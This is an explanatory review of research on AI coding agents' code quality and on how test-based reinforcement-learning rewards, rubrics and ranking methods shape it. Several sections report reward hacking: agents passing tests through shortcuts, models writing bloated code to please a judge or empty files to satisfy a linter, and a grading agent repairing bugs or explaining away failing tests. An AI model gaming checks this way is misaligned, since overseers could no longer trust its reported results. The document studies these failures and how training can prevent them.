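| Lines added per month | +28.6% (13.7) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% (6.7) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (4.8) |
| Cognitive complexity, whole codebase | +41.6% (7.6) |

The effects changed over time, which the averages don't show. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, and made 55 percent more commits. By the third month, both gains had disappeared. Warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months that He and colleagues plotted.

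Much of the increase in warnings seems to come from having more code. In a second model, which holds the size of the codebase and the previous month's warnings constant, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings. Complexity still rose by 9 percent in the same kind of model, which He and colleagues take as evidence that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex. That figure is hard to reconcile exactly with the first model's 41.6 percent. The 9 percent is an effect within one month, but the paper lists lines of code among the first model's controls too, so size alone should not explain the difference. The paper's discussion also gives 25 percent where its results give 41.6, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

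He and colleagues also found that projects with rising complexity or warnings added less code in the following month, and they describe a cycle in which technical debt uses up the gain in speed. Their estimates show that this can't be the main reason the gain vanished, because complexity would have to rise by about 300 percent, or warnings by about 500 percent, to cancel it out. They suggest that many developers got excited, then frustrated, and stopped using Cursor. The increase in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing the configuration files, which supports this explanation.

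Matching uses a project's past, so it can't account for its developers' plans. A developer who is about to build a large feature has a good reason to try Cursor that week, and the burst of new code and added complexity might have followed without it. Adopters and non-adopters had similar trends beforehand, but that doesn't rule this out, because a plan doesn't show up in a project's history until someone acts on it.

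He et al. tested several other explanations. The rises in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made most of the commits, as expected if Cursor caused them. The rises were smaller but still present in very active projects. Nearly half of the adopters (382) may also have used another AI tool, most often GitHub Copilot, and excluding them made the effects slightly stronger. The study therefore compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI help.

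The typical adopter was a small project with three contributors and 51 stars on GitHub. A company that requires code review might have caught more of the problems, or might have kept using the tool after its developers lost interest. Cursor used models available up to August 2025, well before the ones that changed Karpathy's mind about agents.

The study by He and colleagues differs most from GitClear on duplication, where it found no significant rise. Its tool, SonarQube, typically counts a repeated block only if it has at least 10 statements or 100 symbols, whereas GitClear counts repeated blocks of five lines. If agents mostly repeat short passages, both results could be correct. But GitClear's data also cover a later period and many more kinds of project, which could also explain the difference.

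### Changed lines that no test runs

The experiments on later changes found that agents did worse when they inherited mistakes, especially mistakes the existing tests had missed. How often tests miss agents' mistakes depends partly on how much of the changed code they run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured this coverage for merged PRs from five coding agents, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python.

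The researchers ran each project's test suite and recorded which agent-added lines the tests executed. If the agent had changed any tests, they undid those changes and ran the suite again to measure the coverage from the project's own tests. These existing tests executed 61.5 percent of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0 percent in Python. In 64.8 percent of the Python PRs, the existing tests executed none of the changed lines.

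A passing test suite gives no evidence about lines it never runs, and little about lines it runs without checking the result, so these percentages are an upper limit on how much of the code the tests verified.

Agents often don't fill the gap. In a larger set that included unmerged PRs, half of the PRs that changed program code didn't change any tests. When agents did change tests in merged PRs, average coverage rose from 70.5 to 86.1 percent in Java and from 24.8 to 34.5 percent in Python, but a minority of PRs accounted for the whole gain. Three quarters of the Python PRs with no gain added tests that exercised something other than the lines the agent had just written.

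Error handling was the weakest spot. In Java try-catch blocks, 86 percent of the added lines were not run by any test, even counting the agents' own tests. In Python, the figure was 81 percent. The Java figure rests on just 43 lines, but the Python one covers 1,356. Consistent with this, GitClear found that error-masking code is becoming more common, and in CodeThread, changes to how code handles errors or bad input were among the few things that predicted a later failure. People reviewing an agent's PR should probably spend much of their time on the error handling.

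The Python average of 27 percent needs more caution. The tests never ran 58 percent of the added `import` lines, yet Python normally executes these as soon as anything loads the file. Most of the uncovered code must therefore sit in files that the tests never loaded. Some may be scripts or new modules that didn't exist when the tests were written. Others may belong to test suites that didn't fully work on the researchers' machines. So the figure reflects unloaded files more than it reflects agents writing code that is hard to test.

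The type of change also affects coverage, because existing tests are more likely to run a repaired function than a new one. Among the PRs that included test changes, existing tests covered 36.4 percent of the changed lines in Python bug fixes and 18.3 percent in new features. The Java figures were 74.8 and 39.7 percent. Python PRs contained far more new features, which lowers their average coverage, but Java had about twice the coverage for both kinds of work.

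Dipongkor and colleagues had no human PRs for comparison. If developers in the same 34 Python projects also leave three quarters of their changed lines untested, the problem lies with the projects. Those projects would still have reason to be careful about agents, because agents send them more code to check.

### Why a flat revert rate says little about maintainability

Some evidence from real projects looks much better for agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers and found that their output doubled while merge and revert rates stayed flat. This is evidence against the most alarming accounts of AI-written code, because if agents were filling these projects with code that obviously didn't work, reviewers would probably have rejected more of it or teams would have reverted more.

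The absence of a revert is not evidence that code is easy to maintain. Teams revert a change when it causes visible trouble soon after the merge, such as a crash or a failed deployment. They don't revert the `ShippingFeeCalculator` class for being needlessly long. By the time its second weight check confuses a developer a year later, other code will depend on the class, so the developer will naturally patch it again. That takes an afternoon of extra work, but the original change still counts as a success because nobody reverted it.

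A flat revert rate can also hide a growing number of failures. A team that merges 1,000 PRs a year and reverts 2 percent has 20 reverts to deal with. At 2,000 PRs and the same rate it has 40, quite possibly with the same number of people. A team can also only revert what it notices. Reviewers with twice as much to read may miss more problems, which would keep both the merge rate and the revert rate steady while the code got worse.

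Another weakness of merge rates is that they partly measure the work people put into selecting and improving the agent's code. In a study of 567 PRs written with Claude Code, cited by He and colleagues, projects merged 83.8 percent. METR's reviewers, who saw raw first attempts, would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. A developer using Claude Code can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. According to Dipongkor and colleagues, 45.1 percent of the merged PRs in the Claude Code study also needed revisions by a person.

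## What a test-based training reward can and cannot see

A developer can reject a working patch because the code is ugly. During an agent's training, a program usually scores the attempts, and the most common kind only runs the tests.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes late in a model's training, when the model can already program. The AI company gives it a task, such as a bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix. The model attempts the task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests on each patch. Usually an attempt gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, which *CodeLift* (2026), a paper on refining such rewards, calls "a standard recipe" for software engineering agents. The training software then adjusts the model so that it is more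 likely to write what it wrote in the higher-scoring attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the lower-scoring ones.

Tests suit this process because nobody has to read the patches. The Chinese developer Zhipu built more than 10,000 such tasks from real issues in nine programming languages, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026).

How strongly the training reinforces an attempt depends on its advantage, which compares its reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task. *XRPO* (2025) gives the formula used in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method on which most of these recipes build:

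advantage of attempt *i* = (*R*ᵢ − μ) ÷ σ

Here *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose an agent attempts the shop's delivery-surcharge issue eight times and four attempts pass. The mean is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A passing attempt gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1.

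| Attempt | Lines in the patch | Silent fallback | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | No | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 60 | Yes | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 140 | Yes | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 300 | Yes | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 18 | No | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 25 | No | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 30 | No | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 210 | Yes | Fail | 0 | −1 |

The 20-line patch and the 300-line patch both get an advantage of +1. That advantage applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, so training reinforces a needless class in the long patch along with the lines that made the tests pass. Some developers, including Zhipu for agent tasks, leave out the division by σ. The passing attempts here would then get +0.5 and the failing ones −0.5, so the two patches would still get the same advantage.

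If all eight attempts at a task pass, every reward equals the group's mean and the model learns nothing from those attempts. The agent therefore gets no training signal on tasks it reliably solves, where its attempts differ only in quality.

Partial credit separates a nearly correct patch from a hopeless one, but it still gives the same score to any two patches that pass every test. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code with a reward equal to the share of target checks passed, or zero if any pass-to-pass test failed. *CodeLift* gives more weight to the tests that few attempts pass, since a hundred trivial tests can otherwise outweigh one hard one.

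Companies keep using such rewards because they work. After one training pass through 1,700 tasks, the score of Mehta and colleagues' model rose from 60.1 to 64.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, and from 31.0 to 43.4 percent on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks.

### Does the reward favour defensive code?

A reward that ignores length does not by itself make patches longer. If long and short patches pass the tests equally often, the pushes towards longer and shorter patches roughly cancel out over many tasks, and patch length stays about where earlier training left it.

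Training reinforces a habit when attempts with that habit pass more often than attempts without it. In the table, three of the four attempts with a silent fallback pass, but only one of the four without it does. The advantages add up to 3 − 1 = +2 for the attempts with a fallback and 1 − 3 = −2 for the others, so the update makes silent fallbacks more likely. In a single group this difference could be luck, but the effect of a real correlation would add up over thousands of tasks.

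It is plausible that test-based rewards favour defensive code. Tests often cover cases that the task description doesn't mention, and code that returns a default value in such a case might pass, whereas code that stops with an error will usually fail. Pass-to-pass tests also make it safer to add a new layer beside the old code than to tidy it, because tidying adds no reward and may break something. But some tests penalise defensive code. The shop's own tests, for example, check that it refuses a parcel with a weight of zero, so a fallback that accepted the parcel would fail. Confirming that test-based rewards favour defensive code would take an experiment that tracks such code during training.

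*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that experiment. The researchers, most of them at Xiaomi, trained the same starting model twice, once with only the binary test reward and once with an added ranking of the passing attempts by quality. They had Claude Opus 5 grade both models' code on 30 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. The model trained on tests alone averaged 3.70 out of 5 for quality, and the other averaged 4.03. The differences were clearest in how precise and minimal the changes were and how well they avoided side effects.

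Some of that gap may reflect correctness, because the graders' pool included failed attempts and the test-only model was failing more often by then. Its pass rate on DeepSWE was 50.2 percent, against 62.2. In the comparison among passing attempts, which is better evidence, the model trained with the ranking won 69.8 percent of the time on average. But the judge used the same five criteria as the ranking, so this result partly shows that a model learns what its trainers reward. The criteria list "redundant fallback logic" as a fault, but Dong and colleagues don't report it separately. Comparing two trained models also doesn't show that the test reward made the code worse than it was before training.

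Other work shows more directly that a reward can change code in ways nobody asked for. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), models rewarded for fast programs began to remove class wrappers and interface structure that added running time. The researchers attribute this partly to training tasks that accepted code without that structure, and partly to leaving instruction-following examples out of an earlier training stage. The speed reward discouraged extra structure, even when other code needed it.

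The update rule can also favour length. In the original form of GRPO, which Zhipu uses for reasoning tasks, the training divides each attempt's total by its number of tokens. A failed attempt of 1,000 tokens then gets a penalty of −0.001 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens gets only −0.0001, so the training discourages long failures less strongly. Among successes, it reinforces the short ones more strongly. Cursor removed this division when it trained its own coding model because of the bias, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). An attempt's length includes its reasoning and tool calls, so a long attempt can end in a short patch.

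Test-only training has no consistent effect even on the length of whole attempts. Dong and colleagues saw attempts grow rapidly until many hit the limit, while Mehta and colleagues' model needed 24 to 35 percent fewer steps on two benchmarks after training.

### Why every verifier falls short

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that checking a coding agent's solution is becoming harder than producing one, the reverse of what people usually assume. Models now produce complicated solutions easily, and nobody can reliably check them. A verifier only approximates what the user wants, and training widens the gap because a model that gets better at earning the reward also gets better at exploiting the places where the reward is wrong.

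The paper judges verifiers by three properties. Scalability means a company can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness means the verifier's verdicts stay reliable on varied inputs and as the model gets better at earning the reward.

| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
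| Model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Maintainability is mostly in the part of the intent that tests don't check. But the table is too favorable in places, and the team's own experiments with four kinds of verifier qualify it.

The team built tasks from real pull requests and had an agent check whether each description was clear and whether the tests matched it. Some tests did not match, including a kind that expected the program to reproduce a typo from the original fix. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on two SWE-bench variants and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

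Even when the tests were sound, an agent could pass them through a shortcut instead of solving the problem, which is what reward hacking means here. The team added a monitor that examined how the agent worked and reduced the reward for suspicious attempts. The averages below cover three SWE-bench variants, and the last row is the sum of the other two rows.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
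|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Judged by tests alone, the model trained without the monitor was better by almost 8 points. The model trained with the monitor produced clean solutions much more often. But the same monitor was used both in training and to count clean solutions, so any shortcuts it could not detect were counted as clean. "Clean" also describes only how the agent got its result, so a clean solution can still contain a 300-line class that nobody needs.

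It is hard to tell from tests whether a web page looks right, so the team had models judge pages against checklists averaging 26 items. These judges ranked eight coding models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with the human verdict in only 34 to 41 percent of individual head-to-head comparisons. The second result matters more for training, which depends on verdicts on individual attempts.

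When the team rewarded models using judges that saw only source code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer styling and script code to raise their scores. This is a well-documented case of a reward producing bloat, though the reward was a model's judgement, not a test suite. The team fixed the problem with a judge that operates the page in a browser and scores mainly what happens. This made the reward harder to exploit, but also tied it more closely to the page's behaviour and less to its code.

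The team collected 125,528 working sessions between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant. A model labelled each user reply as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening requests, 20.0 percent of replies were rejections and only 3.5 percent were approvals, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next request. The team then trained a model to favour the responses users approved and avoid those they rejected. On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, this model solved 28.1 percent of tasks, compared with 14.8 percent for a model trained only to imitate all the sessions. That 13.3-point gain was the largest across the five benchmarks, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was 5.6 points.

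These benchmarks measure whether the agent completes tasks, so the gains don't show that the code became easier to maintain. The feedback probably contains little about maintainability, because execution errors and misunderstandings account for 78 percent of the rejections, and a user who replies within minutes hasn't yet had to maintain the code.

For whole programs written from a specification, the team had an agent turn the specification into a checklist, test the program and give an overall score. Early versions of this examiner sometimes repaired bugs before grading or explained away failing tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs 67.4 percent of the time, but still more detailed rules lowered that to 59.6 percent. Fine-tuning a model on programs the examiner rated highly gave a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the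 same size. Fine-tuning on all 19,050 programs, without using the examiner, gave 24.8.

The team counted a program as the best if it passed the most tests from the original project. The verifier would have lost points for choosing a simpler design that failed one more test. So even this verifier, the most open-ended of the four, was scored on its agreement with tests.

A bug fix can repair the underlying cause or merely suppress the symptom, and both can pass the tests. *The Verification Horizon* says, "Current binary rewards cannot distinguish among these levels," and lists a reward for such differences as future work. For example, the `distinct()` patch to Django passed its tests but caused trouble later. A training task ends with the patch, so the reward does not account for problems the patch causes the next developer.

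### What developers say they reward

In April 2026 Karpathy guessed that training contained no reward for aesthetics, or one that wasn't good enough. Published recipes show that at least two developers have trained with a reward for aesthetics.

Cursor had described such a reward a month earlier in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Its model earns reward for "correctness, succinctness, and conformance to software engineering principles", with additional rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor also uses written rubrics to evaluate the quality of code and comments. The report says the team occasionally adds new rewards in response to habits the model develops during training. In one example, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in its code comments, which a test suite would not have caught.

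The report describes these rewards only briefly, and its main results cover accuracy and cost, not code quality, so it is hard to tell how much weight style had or whether the reward worked. Even a small style reward can easily go wrong, because the standard formula divides each attempt's difference from the mean reward by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts pass, seven earn 1.00 and one earns 0.98 because of a minor style fault. The mean is 0.9975, the standard deviation is about 0.0066, and the eighth attempt's advantage is about −2.6. Training would then push the model away from that attempt more strongly than from a failed attempt in the earlier example. Cursor stopped dividing by the standard deviation to avoid this.

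Xiaomi is the other developer. Dong and colleagues used their quality ranking in the large training runs that produced MiMo-V2.6-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, applying it to the coding tasks in a broader mix of tasks.

Other published recipes rely more on tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training that "learns directly from execution feedback". *GLM-5* has a separate stage for "task-specific quality", but the examples it gives are writing, question answering, role-playing and translation, not code. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) combines test results with penalties for repetitive and garbled text. It also uses a rubric that penalizes the agent for putting long Python programs into a single command, partly because they are hard to read and maintain. This criterion applies to the agent's commands, which may not end up in the patch.

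None of this shows what Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot reward. Outsiders can only infer it from the models' output, which is weak evidence. METR's reviewers found GPT-5 weaker on quality, for example. That may be because Anthropic rewarded quality more than OpenAI did, but different training data or default style could also explain it.

### Other explanations for poor code

Models learn to program from existing code, much of it mediocre, and might simply be reproducing its quality. For GLM-5, Zhipu relaxed its criteria for including repositories and collected about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, although it tightened the filter on individual issues. SlopCodeBench found that agents' code was more wasteful than the code in maintained human projects, which is some evidence against pure imitation. However, such projects are probably better than public code in general.

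Training data and rewards also work together. The data can give a model the habit of catching every error, and a reward based only on test results does little to correct it. On this account, the reward better explains why the habit persists than how it began.

Agents also lack knowledge that a project's developers share. *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that the real intent behind a task may depend on offline discussions, old conventions or maintainers' expectations, which the task description may omit. Missing context explains only part of the problem, though. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant design rules, most violations remained. Training may be one reason, since an agent has had little practice in following a project's conventions if the tests used in training never checked them.

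Instructions in daily work are also short. The median task in Cursor's internal benchmark, drawn from its engineers' own sessions, has a 390-character description and requires 181 changed lines. The public benchmarks in Cursor's comparison have median descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual require 7 to 10 changed lines. Developers who write two sentences leave most of the design to the agent, and may blame it for choices they didn't rule out.

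But short instructions don't fully explain the problem, because better ones don't solve it. In SlopCodeBench, a prompt that banned common faults made the code leaner at the start but didn't slow the decline in its quality. The models also couldn't simplify microGPT when Karpathy asked them to, which suggests that limited ability is part of the problem, along with habit.

Dong and colleagues provide stronger evidence than Karpathy's remark that the reward is a cause of poor code. They changed the reward while keeping the starting model the same, and the quality of the passing code changed. How much of the poor code the reward accounts for is unknown. A useful next experiment would compare one model's code before and after test-only training, on tasks that it solves both times. This would show whether the reward makes the code more bloated or defensive, or only fails to remove faults that were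 already there.

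## Building code quality into the training reward

A company that wants to reward code quality can score attempts with a static analysis tool, a model that applies a rubric, or a model that ranks whole solutions against each other.

### Rewards from static analysis

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe REAL, a method that scores each program with a fault detector and with unit tests. For maintainability, the detector is MyPy, which checks the types in Python code. It flags functions that lack type annotations and operations on the wrong type, such as arithmetic on a temperature that the program declares to be text. The quality reward is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 if it finds anything at all. The full reward is

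reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of unit tests passed

where α sets the balance. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

The reward includes tests because, in an early attempt by Yao and colleagues, a model rewarded for quality alone learned to produce empty code or only comments, in which a detector finds no faults.

Adding the tests reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it. With α = 0.5, an empty file that runs without an error gets 0.5, all of it for quality. A program that passes every test but lacks one annotation also gets 0.5, all of it for tests. A fully annotated program that fails half its tests gets 0.75, more than either.

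Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 2,038 algorithmic problems and tested them on 519 others. They report that REAL generally produced more programs that passed both the tests and the detector's checks than prompting for maintainable code or fine-tuning on maintainable solutions did. The same detector supplied both the reward and the quality score, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to satisfy MyPy.

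That is useful, but it has little to do with design. With correct type annotations, the shop's `ShippingFeeCalculator` would get the full quality reward despite its silent fallback, while the short function would get zero because it has no annotations.

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, use a weighted sum with more terms:

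reward for a token = λ₁ × syntax + λ₂ × linter + λ₃ × closeness to the original model + λ₄ × task-specific checks

The linter is Ruff, which looks for errors, style faults and some security problems in Python. Unlike the other methods, this one calculates the reward for each token instead of for the whole attempt. The software traces each linter warning back to the tokens that caused it and penalises those. It spreads the test result evenly over the code, since there is no way to tell which tokens made a test pass.

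Training raised the share of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved from 46.0 to 65.3 percent. But Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues measured only correctness and don't say whether the code had fewer linter warnings after training. They also didn't train a version without the linter term in the reward, so their results don't show what that term contributed.

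### Why adding terms can fail

Suppose the reward is pass + 0.5 × quality, where pass is 1 or 0 and quality runs from 0 to 1. On a hard task, the model can submit an empty file, which fails but gets a quality score of 1 from the linter, for a reward of 0.5. If it instead makes a real attempt, with a 20 percent chance of passing and a quality score of 0.4, its expected reward is 0.4.

| | Quality added to the test result | Quality counted only after passing |
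|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Real attempt, on average | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.24 |

Training pushes a model towards whatever earns more on average, so the sum would teach it to submit empty files whenever a real attempt has less than a 30 percent chance of passing. This does the most damage on hard tasks and early in training. Gating fixes this by counting quality only if the attempt passes. But if every attempt at a task fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them.

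*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and finds that fixed weighted sums are common. It advises against any sum that lets other scores make up for failed tests, and recommends gating instead. It also asks researchers to report how results change with the weights and to test what each term contributes, which the linter study did not do.

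In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that easy terms came to dominate a combined reward during training, which they call reward dominance. They trained two small diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which fill in a masked program over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. Besides test results, the reward could include whether the answer contained any code, whether the code parsed, its score from the checker Pylint, and its similarity to a reference solution. The rewards for containing code and for parsing soon came close to their maximum, while the test reward stayed low and erratic. The total rose mostly because of the easy terms.

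The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems, taken from programming contests, on which all three of a model's solutions passed.

| Reward during training | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| Tests and format | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Tests, format, syntax and Pylint | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| All five terms | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| Pylint only | 15.5% | 4.0% |

Extra terms hurt DiffuCoder and mostly helped Dream-Coder, which had learned very little from the tests alone. Dominance can explain only part of this. The advantage is measured from the group's average, so a term that every attempt satisfies cancels out, and only terms that still vary can do harm this way. For example, if all ten attempts at a task fail the tests, small differences in their Pylint scores determine the whole update. But nearly every answer soon satisfied the format term, so dominance doesn't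 explain why adding it cut DiffuCoder's score so sharply. All the runs used the same random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

DiffuCoder also scored higher on HumanEval, an easier benchmark, when trained on Pylint alone (67.1 percent) than when trained with the test reward (53.9 percent). Very little of that gain can have come from code quality, because a reward for producing any code at all raised the score to 65.2 percent.

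Even with perfect gating, a reward based on an analyser covers only what the analyser measures. In CodeThread, the static metrics of the inherited code did not help predict when the next change would fail.

### Does the rubric score the code or the agent?

A rubric can ask for things that no analyser checks. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, had one model write a separate rubric for each issue and another score the finished attempt against it, from 0 to 1. They trained the scoring model on pairs of attempts, in some of which only one passed the tests. In the others, a judge model preferred one attempt under the rubric. The reward has two branches:

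reward for a failed attempt = (1 − γ) × rubric score

reward for a passing attempt = γ + (1 − γ) × rubric score

Here γ is between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, failed attempts score between 0 and 0.3 and passing ones between 0.7 and 1. Any passing attempt scores higher than any failed one, but the model can still learn from a task it never solves, because some failed attempts score higher than others.

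The formula is equivalent to a weighted sum, γ × pass + (1 − γ) × rubric score, although it looks like a gate. The sum in the empty-file example has the same form, with γ equal to two thirds. Every pass beats every failure there too, but the empty file earns more on average than a real attempt that will probably fail. Han and colleagues' guarantee applies to finished attempts, and doesn't stop training from favoring a safe failure over a risky attempt. A higher γ makes this less likely. At 0.9, the empty file would earn more on average only if the real attempt had less than about a 7 percent chance of passing. The rubric gives further protection, since an empty patch doesn't change the function named in the rubric.

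For each of two model sizes, Han and colleagues trained one version with the rubric reward and one with tests alone, starting from the same model. The 30-billion-parameter model resolved 63.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the rubric and 61.1 percent without it, a difference of 12 issues out of 500. The 4-billion-parameter model resolved 38.9 percent with the rubric and 36.2 percent without it. Both models used about 10 percent fewer tokens per issue with the rubric.

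The rubrics contain four kinds of criteria:

- whether the agent worked on the right files and functions
- whether it made the right kind of edit, such as updating an interface or preserving a property that other code relies on
- whether it went about the task in a sensible order, without repeating useless checks
- whether it stayed within a reasonable number of steps

Most of the rubric's criteria concern the agent's conduct. Only the criterion about the edit concerns the code, and it covers what to change more than how to write it. An agent could find the right function, add a needless class there, stop within its budget and still meet every criterion. Han and colleagues do not report any measure of patch quality. Their results suggest that a rubric can make an agent more efficient and perhaps slightly more successful.

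Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes a reward that depends on the quality of the code itself. Cosine, which makes coding agents, trained its model Lumen Outpost from the open model Kimi K2.6. The reward penalised needless branching and nesting, new code that repeats an existing utility, dead code, and departures from the project's conventions. Cosine says it grades each edit inside a reconstructed environment that includes the surrounding codebase, because many faults can't be seen in the edit alone. The shop's duplicate weight check is an example of such a fault.

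Cosine claims a gain of 5.6 points, or about 28 percent, over Kimi K2.6 on a benchmark it calls Slop-Bench, which implies a rise from about 20 to 25.6. Cosine is describing its own product, and it gives no formula or weights. It also doesn't compare the model with one trained the same way without the penalties, so the extra training alone might have produced some of the gain.

### Ranking the attempts that pass

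In September 2026, Dong and colleagues published Gagar, a method that leaves the test reward unchanged and uses code quality only to divide the credit among passing attempts. It takes a group of 16 attempts at each task and keeps only the groups that contain both passes and failures.

A grading agent then gets a workspace with the repository, the patches, the test output and a full record of each attempt. It reads a summary first, opens the parts that need a closer look and can run its own checks. It also sees the failed attempts, because they can reveal a requirement that is easy to miss. It must support every criticism by citing a place in a patch, an event in the record or the result of a check. An attempt that relied on a leaked solution loses all its reward.

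The grader gives each remaining pass a score from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Signs of poor quality |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the approach | 30% | Works around the symptom |
| Precision | 25% | Scattered special cases, redundant fallbacks |
| Minimality | 20% | Unrelated refactoring, redundant helpers |
| Side effects | 15% | Changes to unrelated behaviour |
| Consistency with the codebase | 10% | A new mechanism where the project already has one |

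A patch that scores 4, 3, 4, 3 and 3 has a weighted score of 3.5. Fixed rules then sort the patches into three tiers. The top tier requires at least 4 on every criterion and no serious fault in how the agent worked. The bottom tier is for unrequested rewrites, workarounds written for a particular test, patches with the lowest mark for approach, and patches that score 2 or less on both minimality and side effects. All other patches go in the middle tier. Weighted scores set the order within each tier, but the grader can change it if it cites evidence. The grader leaves patches tied when it has no good reason to separate them.

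The rank determines a factor. The best patch in the top tier gets 1 and the others there get 0.9. The middle tier runs from 0.85 down to 0.4, and the bottom tier gets 0.2. Tied patches get the same factor. The last step is

new advantage = old advantage × factor ÷ average factor of the passing attempts

In the delivery-surcharge example, four of the eight attempts passed. Dong and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so each pass starts with an advantage of +0.5 and each failure with −0.5. Suppose the 20-line patch is in the top tier, the 60-line and 140-line patches are in the middle tier, and the 300-line patch is in the bottom tier because it rewrote the whole module. The average factor is (1 + 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.725.

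| Attempt | Advantage from tests alone | Factor | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 lines) | +0.50 | 1 | +0.69 |
| 2 (60 lines) | +0.50 | 0.85 | +0.59 |
| 3 (140 lines) | +0.50 | 0.85 | +0.59 |
| 4 (300 lines) | +0.50 | 0.2 | +0.14 |
| 5 to 8 (failed), each | −0.50 | none | −0.50 |

The passing attempts still add up to +2, because the shorter patches gain exactly what the 300-line patch loses. Training now reinforces the 20-line patch five times as strongly as the 300-line one. But the long patch keeps a positive advantage, so training still pushes the model towards it, though more weakly than before.

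Gagar never multiplies the discounted advantages by more than 1.5. If the grader had placed the 140-line patch below the 60-line one instead of tying them, the longer patch's factor would have been 0.4, and restoring the full +2 would have needed a multiplier of 1.63. Because the limit is 1.5, Gagar would then shift all eight values so that they add up to zero. The passing attempts would get +0.77, +0.66, +0.32 and +0.17, and each failure would get −0.48.

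Dong and colleagues also tried applying the factors without restoring the lost credit. In the example, the passes would then total only +1.45, against −2 for the failures. Without the restored credit, the average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens over 30 training steps, compared with 46,500 to 69,900 under the full method. At step 28, the pass rate on DeepSWE was 56.2 percent, against 62.2 percent with the full method.

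This shows that the balance between passes and failures matters, but not that Gagar's formula is the best way to keep it. A simpler method would use the factor itself as the reward and subtract the group's average as usual. The 300-line patch would then get −0.16, so training would discourage it even though it passed. Dong and colleagues explain how this differs from their method but report no run that used it. It is still an open question whether training should mildly encourage or mildly discourage a patch that works but sprawls.

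Dong and colleagues ran their main comparison on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters. Gagar's 12-point lead over test-only training at step 28 overstates the benefit, because the test-only run was already deteriorating when they stopped it at that step. The test-only run had scored 58.5 percent on DeepSWE at step 20, about 5 points below Gagar's peak of 63.4 percent at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, the test-only run levelled off at about 59 percent, while Gagar reached 62.5 percent with longer training.

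In Claude Opus 5's blind comparison, Gagar had a win rate of 69.8 percent and took first place in 65.0 percent of the groups, with ties split. Of its attempts, 34.3 percent reached the top tier, up from 25.4 percent for the test-only model, so most still fell short of the grader's standard.

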